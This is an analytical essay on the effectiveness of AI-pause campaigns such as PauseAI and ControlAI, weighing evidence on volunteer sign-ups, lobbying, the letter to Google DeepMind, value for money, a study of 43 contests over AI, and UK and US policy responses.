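Suppose that protests in three capitals raise sign-ups by half, whatever is in the news. Coxon's week brought 681 volunteers, so without the protests it would have brought 681 ÷ 1.5 = 454, and the protests would have added 227. In a week that would otherwise have brought 100, the same protests would have added only 50. If this is roughly right, organising brings in many more volunteers when people are already alarmed, which supports PauseAI's plan to have an organisation ready before the next shock.

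PauseAI could use its own records to estimate how much the protests themselves multiplied sign-ups. It has groups in 17 countries and protested that week in three of them, France, Britain and Germany. If sign-ups rose sixfold there but fourfold elsewhere, the protests may have multiplied them by 1.5. But those three countries have some of the strongest chapters, so sign-ups there might have risen more even without protests. PauseAI could check this by seeing whether sign-ups there also rose more after the Hugging Face break-in.

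It would be even more useful to know how many of the 681 were still active three months later. Maxime Fournes told the *Guardian* that many existing volunteers had also decided to give far more of their time. That extra time could matter more than the new names, but a count of sign-ups does not include it.

### Emails, politicians and press coverage

PauseAI had no way to track how many supporters took part in its campaigns until it introduced Activoice, its emailing tool. In early 2026, before an international AI summit in India, twelve of its chapters ran a joint campaign in which supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. The campaign showed that the chapters could work together, but not that the emails persuaded anyone. ControlAI's supporters have sent over 10,000 emails that led to very few signatures, while a PauseAI volunteer in Tasmania was offered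 a meeting after sending a single letter. Replies and meetings are therefore better measures than the number of emails sent, and PauseAI is setting up a database to log both replies and meetings.

ControlAI mainly counts the legislators who sign its statement. PauseAI UK can cite a more specific result, politicians using its words. Miller believes that three MPs, Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam, drew on the group's notes in a parliamentary debate in December 2025. Mohamed later tabled one of its proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill and asked for its help with questions to ministers. Anyone with the group's drafts could compare them with the official record, which makes this unusually good evidence of influence on individual MPs, though an MP can table an amendment that has no prospect of passing.

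Attendance at events is easier to exaggerate. Miller wrote in his report that a film screening in Parliament "helped to inform MPs and Peers" about AI legislation. When a commenter asked how many had come, he said he believed there were two MPs, one member of the Lords and four or five staff. PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament drew more politicians, with eight MEPs attending.

Da Rui and Fournes note that the BBC and *MIT Technology Review* covered the February march. They also count the photographs of placards demanding a pause that several newspapers used to illustrate articles about public concern over AI. They think these photographs teach readers to see a pause as the natural response to their worries. The photographs alone don't establish that effect, and nobody has yet tested it. Researchers could easily do so by showing people the same article with different photographs.

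### The letter to Demis Hassabis

PauseAI's best candidate for a concession from a company is Google's decision to give the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, part of Google's main family of AI models. A couple of months earlier, in August 2025, PauseAI UK had published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which 63 British politicians accused the company of breaking its public safety commitments. *TIME* broke the story and established that Google had not given the institute access to the previous major model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, before releasing it. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* records that PauseAI had also protested against that release.

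Miller, da Rui and Fournes all introduce this fact with the word "notably", which implies that the letter deserves credit without stating it. That is plausible, because the signers wanted something specific and easy to provide that Google had already promised. But the institute also wanted access and could press for it privately, and Google may have planned to grant it all along.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on what Google would have done anyway. Suppose there was a 60% chance of early access without the letter and an 80% chance with it, and that the letter could not have put Google off. Given that Google did grant access, the chance that the letter made the difference is

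$$\frac{0.8-0.6}{0.8} = 0.25$$

If the chance without the letter was only 20%, the result would be 75%.

Several kinds of evidence would narrow this down:

- The date on which Google and the institute agreed on access. If they agreed before August, the letter can't have caused it.
- Google's practice with earlier models. If it had usually shared them, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a lapse that Google might have corrected anyway.
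- Messages or testimony from people at Google saying that the letter affected the decision.
- The behaviour of other AI companies over the same months. If companies that received no letter also became more open with the institute, something else was probably responsible.

A freedom of information request to the British government might easily settle the date, though officials could refuse to release commercial details. Even if the letter worked, it only got Google to keep a promise about testing, and the institute has no power to block a release. Getting Google to keep that promise would still be more than Stop the AI Race has achieved with its marches. By its July march, the companies had not responded directly to its demand.

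### Is PauseAI good value for money?

Da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 since 2023. The results they list for that money include groups in more than fifteen countries, two training conferences, briefings for over 40 members of the German parliament and the February march. Fournes concludes that, as far as he can tell, no other way of reducing catastrophic risk from AI offers better value.

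PauseAI has done a lot with little money, but its spending total leaves out unpaid work. Fournes worked full-time for two years without a salary. Valued at $60,000 a year, his time alone would add a fifth to that total.

An organisation can also be cheap without being valuable. Da Rui and Fournes say they will watch whether PauseAI's "cost per unit of impact" holds up as it grows, but they don't say what a unit of impact is. If it is a reduction in extinction risk, nobody can measure it. By the same arithmetic as for a blockade, cutting a 10% risk by one part in a million saves 800 lives on average, at $750 each, which is far less than the best global health charities spend to save a life. If the cut is one part in a hundred million, each life costs $75,000, which is far more than those charities spend. If PauseAI has made a pause less likely, as some of its critics fear, its spending has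 done harm.

Donors need to know what additional money would achieve, rather than the average effect of past spending. PauseAI says that it needs $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to carry out its plans, and that it could use $3.5 million. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times its present resources would produce a large, effective movement in under two years. PauseAI has some evidence that lack of money limits it, since volunteers were arriving faster than it could take them in even before September. Its French chapter is better evidence of what funding might achieve. The chapter has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff, and has started ten local groups since December 2025. A donor could test whether more money would build the movement by paying for organisers in cities chosen at random from a list and comparing those cities a year later with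 the others on the list.

Miller's first-year report for PauseAI UK has similar gaps. He cites London's AI protests, the largest of any city since 2023, as evidence of the chapter's effect, but concedes that there are "a million confounders". He mentions several in the report. London has Google DeepMind's headquarters and hundreds of AI safety researchers, and he thinks the British public knows more about the danger than people in similar countries. A competent organiser would probably draw a larger crowd there than elsewhere. The report is more convincing when read with its comments, where Miller answers sceptical questions frankly and gives figures that don't flatter the group.

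### Forty-three contests over AI

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied what happened when people made demands of those who build, use or govern AI. They found 87 possible cases in a database of AI incidents, earlier research and news reports. They kept 43, selecting only cases in which identifiable people had taken concrete action in support of specific demands, and stopped adding cases once new ones revealed no new patterns. One researcher coded all 43 and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and resolved the disagreements by gathering more evidence and discussing it.

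Of the 43 contests in the table, 30 led to some substantive change, 6 led to nothing or a symbolic response, and 7 were still unresolved. In 2020, for example, British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had lowered their exam grades. Google's employees got the company to abandon Project Maven, a military contract. But the two attempts to restrain frontier AI, the 2023 pause letter and the hunger strike against Anthropic, are among the six failures.

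Pi and colleagues found that contests ended quickly when the harm had already happened, someone was clearly responsible and an easy alternative was available. The British government, for example, could use teachers' grades instead. The people who signed the pause letter had none of these advantages, because they were warning of a future harm and their demand threatened the whole industry's commercial plans. Pi and colleagues suggest that campaigners in this position may get further by first collecting evidence and winning procedural safeguards. The letter to Hassabis fits that advice well, but campaigners who expect the first conclusive evidence of harm to be a catastrophe can follow it only in part.

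The 30 successes do not show that 70% of such campaigns succeed, because Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-profile cases and warn that their sources miss quieter ones. Many of the cases are also lawsuits over harm to particular people, which have little in common with a demand to halt an industry. Some of the coding looks generous. For example, they record compensation in a wage-theft case against McDonald's, although the proceedings are continuing according to their own summary. They may have judged the pause letter too harshly by treating the matter as closed in 2023, since any influence it had on governments would have taken longer. Two failures are also far too few to show that demands to restrain frontier AI can't succeed.

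### Public opinion and policy

Americans are already worried about AI. AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (8 October 2026) found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

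The campaigns can't take much credit for public support. In the 2023 poll that Stop AI cites, most Americans already wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence, and PauseAI's protests drew only a handful of people at the time. The questions in later polls differ, so the results can't show how far opinion has moved since, but the campaigns evidently started with a sympathetic public. Answering a poll also takes little effort, and someone who is "somewhat concerned" about extinction may still vote on other issues, such as the price of petrol.

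American policy has not followed public opinion. That autumn Donald Trump said he wanted AI companies to "self-police", according to the *Guardian*. This gap fits both PauseAI's view that voters need organising and the sceptics' view that public opinion matters little on this issue. Comparing how members of Congress behave in otherwise similar districts with and without active local groups would help to decide between the two views.

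The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the Manchester compact Andy Burnham proposed in November would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The plan does not include a pause or a ban. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before any British AI bill.

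Burnham had other reasons to act. ETV Bharat links his call for regulation to an AI-enabled cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. On 15 September, the day PauseAI demonstrated outside Downing Street, his deputy Louise Haigh told a trade union conference that the government should "heed the warnings" of people "at the forefront" of developing AI, a description that fits Coxon much better than PauseAI.

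The clearest sign of the campaigns' influence is the use of Britain's G20 presidency, which ControlAI's supporters in parliament had asked for in September. But officials might have thought of it themselves, since a prime minister who wants an international agreement would naturally turn to a summit he is about to host. The campaigns therefore probably deserve a little credit for the form of Burnham's response and less for its timing. They would deserve much more if the final compact limited the training of new models, because campaigners have been asking for that since 2023 and Burnham has not proposed it.
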